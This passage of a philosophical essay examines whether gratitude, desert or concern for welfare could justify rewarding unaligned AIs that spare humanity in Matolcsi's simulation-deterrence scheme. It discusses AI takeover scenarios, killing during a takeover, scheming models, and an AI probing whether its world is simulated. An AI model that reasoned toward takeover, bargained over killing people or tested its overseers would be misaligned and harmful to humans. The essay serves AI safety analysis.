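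Seneca gave examples of this kind as well. An assassin tried to kill a tyrant with a sword and happened to cut open a tumour that the doctors had been afraid to touch. This cured the tyrant, but he didn't thank the assassin. In the arena, a lion recognized a condemned man as its old keeper and protected him from the other animals. Seneca denied that this was a benefit, because the lion didn't intend to do anyone a favour, and he said the same of a tyrant who lets you live. His reasoning also applies if an AI has no duty not to kill people, so that sparing them is more than it had to do, because the lion had no such duty either and Seneca still denied that it had given the man a benefit.

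Real motives are often mixed, and an AI's might be too. Berkovski imagines Wilfred, who has found three lost rings and can return only one. One belongs to a young bride who misses it badly but has offered no reward. Another belongs to a rich woman who has no use for it but has offered a large reward. The third belongs to a bride who misses it badly and has offered a large reward, and Wilfred returns that one. Perhaps neither the money nor his sympathy would have been enough alone. Berkovski thinks that, on the usual view of gratitude, this bride should pay the reward and also owes him gratitude. Goodwill need not be enough on its own to move the benefactor, as long as the benefactor wouldn't have acted without it.

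Simulators could look for the same mixture in an AI. They could first find a reward just too small to make it give up a lifeless planet. If it then gave up an inhabited planet for the same reward, it must have some concern for the inhabitants, though not enough to spare them without a reward.

Gratitude can help simulation deterrence only with AIs that have some goodwill, but not enough to spare people without an incentive. An AI with plenty of goodwill would have spared people anyway, so it may be owed thanks but needs no incentive. An AI with no goodwill needs the incentive but is owed no gratitude, and if it is familiar with Simmons's work, it will know this. This is a serious limit because Matolcsi most hopes to persuade AIs that don't care about people at all.

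Berger and Simmons do recognize a different kind of obligation that selfish people can have to each other. If you and your neighbours share the work of maintaining a well, you must do your part even if each of you only wants the water. A cautious AI might appeal to this obligation instead of gratitude, but everyone in such an arrangement benefits from it, whereas the members of the rewarding civilization get nothing from a simulated AI's restraint, however much the AI gives up.

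Even if an AI really cares about people, there may be no one who owes it gratitude. A failed attempt to help can earn gratitude, but only from the people the benefactor was trying to help, and an empty simulation contains no such people. Any inhabitants of a simulation could owe the AI gratitude if they are better off than they would have been without it.

Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people owe gratitude to a state that rules them, and humans in a lasting AI takeover would be in a similar position. Some readers find in Plato's *Crito* the argument that citizens should obey the state out of gratitude for what it has done for them. Critics reply that a state has a weaker claim to gratitude because it forces its benefits on people and then makes them pay for them. The same objection applies to an AI that rules the Earth for a billion years without asking anyone.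 Simmons would add that you owe nothing for a benefit you did not want from that particular benefactor, such as college fees from a father who used to abuse you. McConnell and Weiss disagree, especially if you accept the money. But people under an AI's rule can hardly refuse to stay alive, so their acceptance of that benefit shows little about whether they owe gratitude.

If humans regain control because the AI handed it back, the AI resembles a thief who returns a stolen car. The owner will be relieved, but probably won't feel indebted. It would be different if the car came back in far better condition. Matolcsi's AI hands over power to a successor that shares human goals, which could be worth more to people than everything they lost. An AI that refuses early can meet most of the conditions for gratitude more easily, as long as it refuses for the sake of the people it would have harmed.

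### What a grateful civilization would give

Suppose an AI passes every test. It refused to join a takeover because it cared about people, and they know this. They should remember what it did, wish it well and thank it. Berger and Richard Swinburne thought only a visibly costly gift can show how grateful you are for a very great favour. According to Simmons, you are normally quite free to decide when and how to return a favour. Paul Camenisch warned against returning it too quickly or too exactly, because the benefactor might think you were paying a bill.

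You have less freedom in how you show gratitude when your benefactor is in trouble. In Segal's example of the two shops, sending flowers would not have been enough. The woman had saved the man's life, he might never have another chance to return the favour, the profits meant little to him compared with what the shop meant to her, and she had asked. An AI that refused to join a takeover might be in her position if humans were about to delete it. Storing it would cost them almost nothing, and it could ask them to. Walker thought that a grateful person should also be especially reluctant to harm a benefactor, even in ways that would be acceptable towards a stranger. Gratitude therefore gives people a fairly definite reason to keep the AI in existence, but a much vaguer one to give it planets.

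The return owed to a benefactor should normally increase with both the size of the benefit and what the benefactor gave up. Manela's *Negative Feelings of Gratitude* describes a factory worker, Robyn, who loses her hand by putting it into a machine so that her colleague Yonas can pull out both of his. Because he gained so much and she lost so much, Yonas should be prepared to give up a lot if she ever needs his help. An AI that took the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth alone would have given people far more than Robyn gave Yonas, while giving up very little. The size of the benefit would then suggest a much larger return than the size of the sacrifice, and the usual accounts of gratitude don't settle how to combine the two.

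The debt might also grow over time. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* argues that you can owe more gratitude as a kind act turns out better than anyone foresaw, if the benefactor's hopes for you were broad enough to include the results. An AI that hoped humanity would do well could have a stronger claim after a million good years than it had at first. The claim would not grow if the AI had only wanted to stay out of trouble, because it would have had no such hopes.

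Matolcsi chose the figure of ten planets so that an AI would take the deal, and the considerations above don't lead to that number. If an AI thought there was only a one in 101 chance that it was in a simulation, it would have to be offered more than a hundred planets. Grateful people would have no reason to give ten times as much just because the AI had been more sceptical.

The AI also could not insist on a reward. Christopher Wellman argues that nobody has a right to gratitude, and concludes that gratitude is a virtue rather than an obligation. Manela thinks there are obligations of gratitude, but that a benefactor can only reproach someone for neglecting them, not demand that they be fulfilled. On Weiss's view, an AI that demanded a reward from its makers could lose its claim altogether, because the demand would show that its help was a loan.

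### Whether goodwill calls for a reward at all

Berkovski has a more basic objection. Philosophers say that gratitude responds to disinterested goodwill, but also that you owe your benefactor something in proportion to what you received. He thinks these claims are inconsistent. A benefactor who only wanted to help you got what they wanted when the help arrived, so you owe them nothing more. If you do still owe them something, the two of you were making an exchange.

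Berkovski gives the example of someone who saves an acquaintance from bankruptcy out of goodwill. The acquaintance thanks him warmly and praises him to everyone. Years later the rescuer is about to go bankrupt himself, and the acquaintance could easily help but refuses. Seneca, Berger and Simmons would all call this ingratitude. Berkovski argues that they must therefore believe the thanks were never enough, and that the debt remains until the acquaintance returns help of roughly equal value. He concludes that this supposed duty of gratitude makes no sense.

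The best answer starts from Walker's view that a grateful person helps a benefactor mainly for the benefactor's own good. The acquaintance is ungrateful because he doesn't care what happens to a man who once cared what happened to him, and this criticism doesn't assume that he owes a debt. If the rescuer had stayed rich, the acquaintance might never have had to do anything more for him. Another example from Manela supports this. A stranger called Remy helps Yves pick up his spilled groceries, and the next day Yves reads that burglars have killed her. If he feels no more than he would about anyone else in the newspaper, he is ungrateful, even though he has no way to repay her.

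This answer meets the objection, but it also makes gratitude a weaker reason to reward the AI. If gratitude means caring how a benefactor fares, what people should do for the AI depends on what it needs, and an AI that is safe and comfortable may need very little. People might also find it hard to care about what it wants. They might gladly protect an AI that had refused to harm them but see no point in covering ten planets with paperclips for it.

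Berkovski suggests replacing gratitude with reciprocity. Everyone knows that a transfer of something valuable calls for a fitting response, so accepting one and giving nothing back is cheating. Reciprocity looks promising for a cautious AI in that it requires neither a promise nor much goodwill, but it does require the AI to have transferred something. The lives it spared already belonged to the people living them, so Cicero's point about bandits applies here too.

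### Debts that outlive the people who incurred them

Groups seem to owe gratitude as individuals do, so a civilization might too. McConnell argues that institutions can owe it to individuals, and Segal gives the example of a neighbourhood that holds a lunch for the volunteers who cleaned up its garden. It is less clear how people could owe gratitude for something that happened before they were born.

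Later generations might inherit a debt of gratitude through an institution that has lasted. A university can reasonably honour a donor who died two hundred years ago because the university that accepted her money still exists. Humanity as a whole currently has no such institution. Some government or successor body would have to acknowledge what the AI did, and that body or whatever replaced it would have to keep a record for as long as the AI might wait for a return. Over a million years, the most likely form of ingratitude would be forgetting the favour, which Seneca thought was the worst form.

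Later generations might instead say that the AI benefited them directly, because they would never have been born if it had joined the takeover. Some philosophers, including McConnell, would reject this because they hold that benefiting someone means making them better off than they were before, and before you were born there was nobody to make better off. But later generations also grew up with cities, languages and libraries that the takeover might have destroyed, and they are better off for having them. Whether they owe the AI anything for this depends on whether it was thinking of them or only of the people alive at the time.

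## Judging whether a sparing AI deserves a reward

An AI that spares the inhabitants of an empty simulation has benefited nobody, so nobody owes it gratitude. It might still deserve something, because desert depends on what the AI did, not on whether anyone benefited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a racing driver who outperforms everyone else but hits debris and crashes just before the finish. Under the rules, the winner is whoever crosses the line first, so the driver has no right to the win, but you could reasonably say that the driver deserved it.

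### Desert without a rule or a pledge

A claim about desert has three parts: who deserves something, what they deserve, and the fact about them that makes them deserve it, which philosophers call the desert base. If a student deserves a reward for writing the best essay of the year, the desert base is the quality of the essay. Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 work shaped the modern debate, listed cases that few people would dispute, such as an athlete who deserves a prize for excelling and a worker who deserves compensation for an injury caused by an employer's negligence. Feinberg saw no reason to limit desert to people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a beautiful ancient city that deserves preservation. Some philosophers think this uses the word "deserves" too loosely, but an AI that can plan and choose is a much better candidate for desert than a city.

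Entitlement differs from desert because it comes from a rule. Suppose a rich man leaves everything to a cruel grandson who is already wealthy, and nothing to a kind one who is poor. The cruel grandson is entitled to the money, since the will is valid, but he doesn't deserve it. Similarly, if the rewarding civilization passed a law granting ten planets to every sparing AI, each AI would be entitled to its planets whether or not it deserved them.

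Feinberg thought that people primarily deserve attitudes, such as approval or contempt, and that grades, prizes and punishments express those attitudes. So even if an AI deserved the approval of everyone who heard what it did, it would still be unclear whether ten planets are a fitting way to express that approval.

You can also deserve something that nobody has a duty to provide. Hard-working people may deserve good luck, but it isn't anyone's job to give them any. The rewarding civilization might therefore agree that a sparing AI deserves to do well but deny having any duty to help it. That would be a poor excuse if the civilization had simulated the AI to test it, because it would then be responsible for responding to the result, as an examiner is responsible for marking an exam.

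### When there was nobody to spare

Feinberg also held that you can deserve something only because of a fact about you. An AI in an empty simulation may have chosen not to kill billions of people it took to be real, even though there was no one there to spare. That choice is a fact about the AI, so it can serve as a desert base. Similarly, a woman who dives into a freezing river to save what she thinks is a child deserves just as much admiration if it turns out to be a coat.

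Simulation deterrence, though, works by making the AI doubt that its world is real. An AI that holds back when it is 90% sure it is in an empty simulation has refused to take what it believes is a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Taking that chance would be terrible, so the doubt alone doesn't cancel the AI's claim to a reward. But suppose the woman was nearly sure that she was looking at a coat, and dived because she had heard that a television crew was giving prizes to rescuers. Most people would admire her less, mainly because she dived for a prize.

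### The act, the sacrifice and the motive

The political theorist David Miller thinks people can deserve a reward without having moral motives. As Knight reports in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, Miller considers it "a characteristic mistake of philosophers writing on this topic" to suppose otherwise. For Miller, it is enough that people do something their community values and that the act is sufficiently within their control. A sprinter who runs only for the money still deserves the medal. On this view, an AI that spares humans purely to get ten planets could deserve the planets, because the humans would value being alive.

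Knight accepts that a selfish act can deserve a reward, but only if morality also favours it. He imagines a saleswoman who can sell food, medicine or clothes to the poor. Food and medicine would help them equally, but medicine would earn her more. Since her own interests also count, selling medicine is the better choice and deserves more. Clothes would earn her the most but help her customers much less, so selling them deserves less than selling either food or medicine.

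An AI with the power to take over also has three options: it can refuse, seize the world and leave people alive, or seize the world and kill them. Leaving them alive is far better than killing them, and it also benefits the AI if the AI is in a simulation. Compared only with killing them, sparing them looks as deserving as selling medicine. But the AI could also have refused, and compared with refusing, taking over the world was wrong. Whether the AI deserves anything on Knight's view depends on whether you assess the sparing alone or everything it did.

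If an AI rewrites its code so that it can't harm humans, any credit it deserves is for making that change while it still had a choice. It doesn't earn more by leaving humans alone for the next billion years, because that takes no further decision.

You could instead try to measure desert by what the AI gave up. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi points out that this may be much more than one planet. The fastest way to start spreading through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and the philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi would give an AI that minded the delay considerably more than it expected to lose.

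Giving up three galaxies sounds like an enormous sacrifice, but sacrifice seems to increase what you deserve only if your act was already admirable for some other reason. The obvious candidate is the motive. A lorry driver who misses a delivery bonus because he stopped for children on a crossing has lost real money, but he could have earned it only by running them over, and nobody thinks he deserves to be compensated.

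Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denies that his action has moral worth. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, explains that he does right only by accident, because his reasons for pricing fairly have nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. This would be true even if the profit motive always led to right actions.

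Simulation deterrence is an attempt to build that world for AIs. If it worked perfectly, every AI that cared only about planets would spare humanity, and on Arpaly's account none of them would deserve more credit than the shopkeeper. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that desert could replace the promise, because the promise is meant for those AIs.

According to Arpaly, someone deserves praise for a right action if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view and argues against the idea, often attributed to Kant, that they must do it *because* it is right. This difference could matter a great deal for an AI. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing. He resolves to turn Jim in but can't, and decides he must be a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't because he has come to see Jim as a person,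 so he deserves praise for an act he thinks is wrong.

An unaligned AI might be in Huck's position. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips and it calculates that it could make more by using the atoms in human bodies, but it can't bring itself to kill people because years of conversation have left it unable to treat them as material. It might report this as a fault in its planning. Arpaly and Markovits could still say that it spared people for the right reason.

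Wanting to do right is not enough either. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who would like to kill Tamara but doesn't, because he believes it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, but not anyone else. Ron sincerely tries to do his duty and succeeds, but he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her. An AI that spared humanity because it thought killing English speakers was wrong would likewise deserve no praise.

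An AI might also have spared humanity both because it didn't want to hurt anyone and because it wanted the planets, with either motive strong enough on its own. Fearnley (2022) defends a "counterfactual view", on which praise depends partly on what would have motivated the agent in other circumstances. We can usually only guess at this with people, but the simulators could restart the same AI in a world where nobody had proposed a reward and see what it did.

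### Whether doing your duty deserves more than praise

Many philosophers deny that you owe gratitude to someone who only did their duty. But on Arpaly's account, that person can still deserve praise if they did it for the right reason.

But an AI that deserves praise for sparing humanity may not deserve the planets it wants. Knight notes that if he plays an informal game of tennis unusually well, he deserves at most some praise, and it would be unjust for the state to raise his income because of it. Similarly, a nurse who has had a thousand chances to poison her patients and has never considered it deserves her wages and her good name, but nobody would propose paying her a bonus for not poisoning them.

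A reward seems more appropriate when doing your duty was very hard. George Sher and Julian Lamont suggest that people deserve something when giving it to them properly respects some value. Someone who saves a life may deserve a reward because rewarding them respects both courage and human life. This could justify a large reward for an AI that passed up control of the galaxy out of concern for the people in its way. An AI that passed up one planet in the hope of being given ten showed no courage, and the civilization would have to decide whether giving it ten planets to turn into paperclips is a good way to honour human life. A monument might honour human life better, but the AI probably wouldn't value it.

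### Motives that came from training

If an AI cares about people, its concern probably came from its training. Its makers chose what it learned from and which of its responses to reinforce, so you might think they deserve the credit.

This thought rests on the principle that you can deserve something only because of what you are responsible for. Fred Feldman challenged the principle in 1995 with the example of a restaurant that carelessly serves bad hamburgers. The customers who fall ill deserve an apology and compensation, though they aren't responsible for being ill. Smilansky replied that everyone deserves a certain baseline, and can lose their claim to it only through something they are responsible for. The customers have fallen below the baseline through no fault of their own, so they deserve to be brought back up to it. Feldman answered that this didn't save the principle. His answer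 led Smilansky to conclude, in *The connection between responsibility and desert* (1996), that he hadn't distinguished clearly enough in his earlier paper between two ways responsibility can be a condition for desert. Responsibility may be needed to deserve something beyond the baseline, or it may be needed only to lose one's claim to the baseline.

Whoever is right, the hamburger case can't justify giving the AI its ten planets. An innocent victim deserves compensation, and an AI whose makers gave it miserable or impossible goals might too, but that AI would deserve it even if it had killed nobody and spared nobody. An AI deserves more than other AIs for sparing people only if it is responsible for sparing them.

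In *Desert and Responsibility* (1996), Cupit rejects the principle that you must be responsible for what makes you deserving. He points out that if you had to be responsible "all the way down", it is hard to see how anyone could deserve anything. The best marbles player deserves to win, and we don't ask where the skill came from. But Cupit thinks rewards and punishments are a special case because, unlike prizes, they presuppose responsibility.

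This lets the AI avoid the problem of training if the ten planets are a prize. They resemble one in some ways, because Matolcsi has published the conditions and the simulators check whether the AI has met them before handing anything over. But a civilization that never announced a competition has no prize to give, just as nobody can deserve first prize in a race that nobody organized. An AI relying on desert without a promise therefore has to deserve a reward, so Cupit's condition still applies to it.

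The condition may not be hard to meet. Arpaly says Huck Finn deserves praise for responding to moral reasons, however he became able to do so. He didn't train his own conscience, and she gives him no credit for self-improvement. We praise people for acting on consciences they got from their parents and luck. An AI could likewise deserve praise for acting on a concern for humans that its training happened to produce.

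The AI would have a weaker claim to a reward if engineers had trained it specifically to leave humans alone after a takeover, so reliably that nothing would change its behaviour. It would then be more like an airbag, which protects people but deserves no reward for it. But engineers with that much control would be unlikely to end up with an unaligned AI, so any scruples an unaligned AI has are likely to be partly accidental.

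John Rawls argued that nobody deserves their native talents, the family they were born into, or even the character that lets them make an effort. Many readers have concluded that people therefore deserve very little or nothing. If the rewarding civilization agreed with them, it would conclude that a sparing AI deserves nothing from it, and that the same is true of any person, however kind.

David Hume had a more practical objection. He thought any society that distributed goods by merit would ruin itself, because people know too little about each other's merit and are too inclined to overestimate their own. This worries me less in the case of a simulated AI. The simulators built its world and have a complete record of what it did there, and their superintelligent friends could presumably interpret its reasoning. Rawls's argument is harder to answer, because no amount of information would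 help. A civilization that can trace every decision back to its causes might find his argument more convincing than we do.

### Killing on the way to power

So far the AI has harmed nobody in the course of taking over. Matolcsi expects that it might need to use some violence, and he sets out a scale of payments that allows for this:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | Ten planets |
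| Kills some of them during the takeover | A deduction in proportion to the number killed |
| Permanently leaves at least some population alive and free | Still two planets |
| Also makes improvements to the Earth that Matolcsi's future self approves of and its inhabitants don't really disapprove of | Ten more planets |

Taken literally, the proposal would let an AI that killed four of eight billion people keep five of its ten planets. This is absurd as a judgement of what the AI deserves. A kidnapper who shoots half of his hostages doesn't deserve half of the reward for releasing them all.

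Miller thinks that revealing a bad character while performing can reduce what someone deserves for the performance, which suggests adding up the good and the bad. Knight doesn't think skill or success can offset a crime in this way. Miller had said it is not incoherent to think that the mastermind of a bank robbery deserves more of the loot than the getaway driver. Knight thinks the mastermind deserves less than the driver, and the driver less than the safecracker who pulled out at the last minute, because "greater wrongdoing should not receive greater rewards".

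Killing millions of people to save time would be hard to excuse on the ground that the AI meant no harm. A paperclip maximizer doesn't hate the people it kills, and Arpaly thinks that, other things being equal, a wrong done out of ill will deserves more blame than the same wrong done out of indifference. But Arpaly adds that an indifference deep enough to let someone kill for profit is much worse than a taste for minor cruelty.

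The two planets make much more sense as an incentive. If an AI that had killed most of humanity could no longer gain anything, it would have no reason to spare the rest. Matolcsi doesn't expect the deductions to prevent much killing. An AI racing to take over before its rivals might use nuclear weapons, because losing some of the ten planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance at the universe.

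An AI would have a better claim to deserve the ten further planets for improvements. Matolcsi's examples of improvements are ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother people too much, and running a pleasant afterlife for those who agree to have their brains uploaded. The AI wouldn't owe anyone these things, so providing them would go beyond its duty, though it might do so only to get the planets.

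If Knight is right about the safecracker, an AI that never joins a takeover should get a larger reward than one that takes over and behaves well afterwards. Matolcsi's rule, however, guarantees a simulated AI that decides not to scheme only as much reward as one that seizes the world and hands it back. His reason is practical: "Not to create perverse incentives".

Treating an AI that never schemed as well as one that hands back the world is enough to remove the perverse incentive, but desert seems to require treating it better. The rule allows this, since it only sets a minimum. But the proposal applies the rule to AIs that want only to survive or to finish some limited task, and an AI of that kind that hands back the world is already certain to get what it wants. The simulators can't improve on that certainty for the AI that never schemed, so to give it more they would have to find something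 else it values.

### Paying an AI what it takes

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, described a theory that would remove all these conflicts. On this theory, saying that someone deserves a reward for a service just means that it is expedient to reward them, so that they and others will expect similar rewards and do similar things. A sparing AI would deserve ten planets because giving it that reward would lead AIs to spare people.

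The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains the example of a maniac who threatens to murder a dozen hostages unless he gets half an hour of prime-time television. Giving him the half hour may be the best thing to do, but he doesn't deserve it. An incentive, unlike a reward, need not treat the recipient as having done right, or even as being conscious. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that people can make deals with an AI as long as it acts as though it can make them, whether or not it has any inner experience.

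Lukas Finnveden, who writes about how humans might cooperate with unaligned AIs, gave the clearest example of the conflict in August 2025. He discussed how an AI company should compensate AIs that help it, for instance by revealing that they don't share its goals. Ideally, the company and the AI would agree on compensation beforehand. But an AI might have to help before it could negotiate, so he proposed that the company give it comfortably more than the minimum needed for it not to regret helping.

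Finnveden saw that this would be unfair. Suppose a paperclip maximizer that would happily destroy humanity and a staple maximizer that has scruples about harming people each have a one in ten chance of seizing a hundred planets. By helping humans instead, each gives up ten planets in expectation. The paperclip maximizer will regret helping unless it gets more than ten planets. If the staple maximizer dislikes the thought of hurting people as much as it would dislike losing eight planets, it will be content with slightly more than two. The company would pay the ruthless AI about five times as much for the same help, because it had fewer scruples.

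Finnveden warned that, in the worst case, an AI might rewrite its preferences to be more aggressive so that it would be offered a larger reward. He thought later technology could probably detect this, so the company could make a rule against it. The rule wouldn't help the staple maximizer, which had its scruples from the start.

Matolcsi's flat reward of ten planets is fairer in this respect, but he would offer more to an AI that wants something cruel than to one with gentler hobbies. If an AI's great joy were hunting foxes, he would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that can't feel anything, which it would find less authentic.

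Other proposals suggest that the reward needed to secure an AI's cooperation could vary widely. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that a sufficiently risk-averse unaligned AI might cooperate for about ten cents a day, though it also gives moral reasons to pay more. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a powerful AI that always wants more might ignore any offer smaller than a substantial fraction of control over the future. A commenter on that proposal suggested basing the reward on the AI's values and offering much more to AIs that value every additional planet as much as the last.

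The following table compares four AIs. The first refuses to join a takeover because it cares about the people it would harm. The second is the staple maximizer. The third has no scruples but stays out because the takeover might fail. The fourth is a paperclip maximizer that takes over, kills some people and spares the rest to get the reward.

| AI | Place by desert | Payment needed | Place by payment |
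|---|---|---|---|
| Caring refuser | 1 | None | 4 |
| Scrupulous staple maximizer | 2 | A few planets | 2 |
| Timid AI | 3 | About ten cents a day | 3 |
| Ruthless paperclip maximizer | 4 | Ten planets, or far more | 1 |

Ranking the AIs by desert this way assumes that motives matter. If Miller is right that they don't, the first three may deserve about the same, since none of them harmed anyone. The paperclip maximizer still comes last. It could come first only if desert depended on how much an AI gave up, which in this case was the chance to kill the remaining people.

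Finnveden wondered whether some version of his rule could avoid penalizing AIs that had better preferences to begin with. The civilization could offer all four AIs the reward needed to persuade the most ruthless one, and give the caring refuser something more. Neither step would weaken any AI's reason to spare people. But the civilization couldn't also give the paperclip maximizer only what it deserves, because then the AI that most needed a reason to spare people would no longer have one.

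## Separating what every AI is owed from what a sparing AI is owed

Gratitude and desert depend on what an AI did, but concern for its welfare doesn't. A prison doctor sets an inmate's broken leg whether he committed fraud or murder. If an AI's life can go well or badly for it, a benevolent civilization has the same kind of reason to treat it well, even if it killed everyone in its simulated world. The civilization might decide that a killer's happiness matters less than an innocent AI's, but then it would be judging what the killer deserves.

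This makes kindness an awkward basis for simulation deterrence. Suppose the civilization had planned to give every AI a server, but concern for AI welfare persuades it to give every AI a planet instead. An AI that has just seized power now expects a planet whether it kills people or spares them, so the prospect of a planet gives it no reason to spare them.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are similarly doubtful about protective rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and powerful AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. A right not to suffer needless harm, which the law already gives some animals, would have "little effect" on this. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that such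 a right could make AIs more secure only by reducing human control, so AIs would expect humans to violate it under pressure. Salib and Goldstein prefer rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, because both sides gain from trade and would lose by fighting.

The rewarding civilization is less tempted to break its word because a simulated AI can't threaten it. But even perfectly reliable kindness won't deter an AI from destroying humanity if every AI receives that kindness whether or not it spares humanity.

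### Which AIs have a welfare

*AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future AIs could realistically have welfare under every major theory of wellbeing. Hedonism, one of these theories, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. On other theories, a life goes well when you get what you want, which an AI might do without feeling anything. Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) took a view of this kind, that welfare requires something like real goals or desires rather than experience. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing could still have a claim to the civilization's concern, though it would have none if hedonism is right.

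The simulators can't avoid the question by building only AIs that feel nothing. They can use actors for the people in a simulation but not for the AI, because they are testing its choice. Matolcsi argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if simulators refused on principle to create a conscious AI, a conscious AI that took over the real world would know its world was real and would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. The scheme therefore needs simulators willing to create beings that may be able to suffer.

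### The floor and what it is for

Matolcsi's rule is that every AI should end up satisfied with having been created, but he doesn't think this always requires giving it eternal life. The server goes beyond the rule. In a footnote, he describes it as something the simulators would usually give "out of generosity", even to AIs that don't cooperate.

An AI could test whether its world was a simulation by setting out to create a being so miserable that it could never be glad to exist, because decent simulators would have to step in. They would stop the AI without punishing it, but this is the one case where they might withhold its server. The floor therefore combines freedom from punishment, which the simulators owe every AI, with a server, which is a gift they can take back.

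Matolcsi also has a strategic reason for wanting every AI to gain from its own creation. If the simulators tormented AIs that refused to cooperate, that would be a threat, and a clever AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. But if even an AI that refuses is better off than if it had never existed, the simulators are only making it an offer. A modest floor can therefore help deterrence, because it makes the extra reward acceptable to an AI that won't give in to threats. The argument supports only a modest floor, since the AI only has to come out slightly ahead.

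### What simulators owe an AI they have deceived

People who create an AI have duties to it that strangers don't. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, compare these duties to those of a parent to a child or a god to a creature. Besides creating the AI, Matolcsi's simulators lie to it about its whole world, put a planet within its reach to see what it will do, and watch it throughout. According to Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, confining, monitoring and modifying an AI is likely to wrong it deeply if it merits moral consideration. AI companies today can at least argue that they need to protect people from a system they don't understand, but the rewarding civilization is already safe and builds these AIs to test them.

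It may owe them compensation for this. Transformer reports that Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that AI companies should compensate AIs they deceive in safety evaluations. By that standard, every simulated AI has a claim to compensation, whatever it chose to do. Similarly, a psychologist who stages a robbery to see which volunteers will help has to pay all the volunteers, including those who don't help.

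A sparing AI could reply that the deception harmed it more. It gave up a planet and permanently rewrote its own code, perhaps to protect people who were never there. The law often compensates people for money they spent because they relied on a false statement, and the AI's claim is similar. It might justify a small extra reward, but probably not ten planets. The AI lost very little, because the simulators would have stopped it from using the Earth anyway. If they compensate it for what it thought it was losing, they owe it one planet in the simplest case. One planet would persuade a paperclip maximizer to spare people only if it thought it was more likely than not in a simulation.

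Concern for the AI could also lead the civilization to run no simulations at all. The surest way to avoid wronging such AIs is not to create them, and Bradley and Saad see a presumption against creating them. Matolcsi accepts a narrower version of this. He imagines an AI that is miserable in proportion to how much of the universe isn't paperclips, but doesn't want to be shut down because it still hopes to make more paperclips. His simulators would never create this AI, since it could never be glad to exist. But a real AI of this kind could infer from this that its world was real, and kill everyone.

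Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would keep the principle despite this drawback. But any AI of a kind that the civilization would refuse to create could reason the same way. The more scrupulous the simulators are, the greater the number of real AIs that can tell they aren't in a simulation.

### What an AI wants and what is good for it

Even if the simulators owe an AI a good life, covering ten planets in paperclips may not provide one, because this might satisfy the AI's goal without doing the AI any good. Similarly, someone who campaigns to save a forest on the other side of the world gets what she wants if the forest survives, but she may be no better off, especially if she never hears about it.

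On the hedonist view, the paperclips benefit the AI only if it enjoys them, and the simulators could probably produce the same enjoyment with fewer resources by showing it convincing pictures. If welfare consists in getting what you want, pictures wouldn't be enough, because the AI wants paperclips to exist, not just to believe that they do. But some people who hold this second view count only desires about your own life, in which case real paperclips might not benefit the AI either.

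A civilization that cared only about the AI's welfare might therefore make it content and keep the planets. This would be useless as an incentive for a paperclip maximizer to spare people, because its own contentment matters to it only if that leads to more paperclips.

Finding out what an AI wants is also hard. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tried to stop the company's Claude 3 Opus model from lying about tasks it objected to. They let it object openly and sometimes offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, but the offer of money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish.

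Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reports two trials that offered the later Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model accepted the donation in one trial and declined both options in the other, and both times it denied having the kind of hidden preferences the experimenter was looking for. The simulators would have better evidence, because they would have a complete record of what an AI did.

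### Goals that a decent civilization would refuse to serve

Matolcsi would let an AI fill its ten planets with rats on heroin, a goal he considers neither valuable nor objectionable. (The rats might be a harder case than he allows, since they have welfare too.) But an AI trained on human writing might have strong wishes about what happens to people or other sentient beings, and helping it fulfil them could be an atrocity.

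Matolcsi proposes negotiating for something acceptable that the AI likes just as much, as with the robot foxes. He would even give the AI a large reward outside the simulation if it bound itself not to do the things people find most objectionable, because in the real world it might otherwise do them across the universe.

This is harder if the AI's goal concerns the particular people in its world, such as arranging their marriages and choosing their work. The simulators can't let it do that to conscious people, and if the people are actors, the AI may lose interest when it finds out. Matolcsi concedes that there may be no deal to make with some AIs. Such an AI could decide that it has nothing to gain by cooperating, even if its world is a simulation, and so destroy the Earth.

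The simulators would still have a welfare reason to look after this AI. They could give it a comfortable server and interesting company, and it might come to enjoy its life there. But they would have failed to deter its real counterpart, because comfort was never what the AI wanted.

### Treating AIs well before they can take over

The rewarding civilization decides how to treat an AI after the test is over, but humans could also treat it well much earlier, while they still control it, and this might protect them. An AI considering a takeover must weigh an attempt that might fail against the life it will have if it does nothing. If that life is wretched, it may attempt a takeover even when the odds are poor. Treating it well enough that it already has most of what it wants gives it a reason to hold back, as long as it would lose that treatment by trying and failing.

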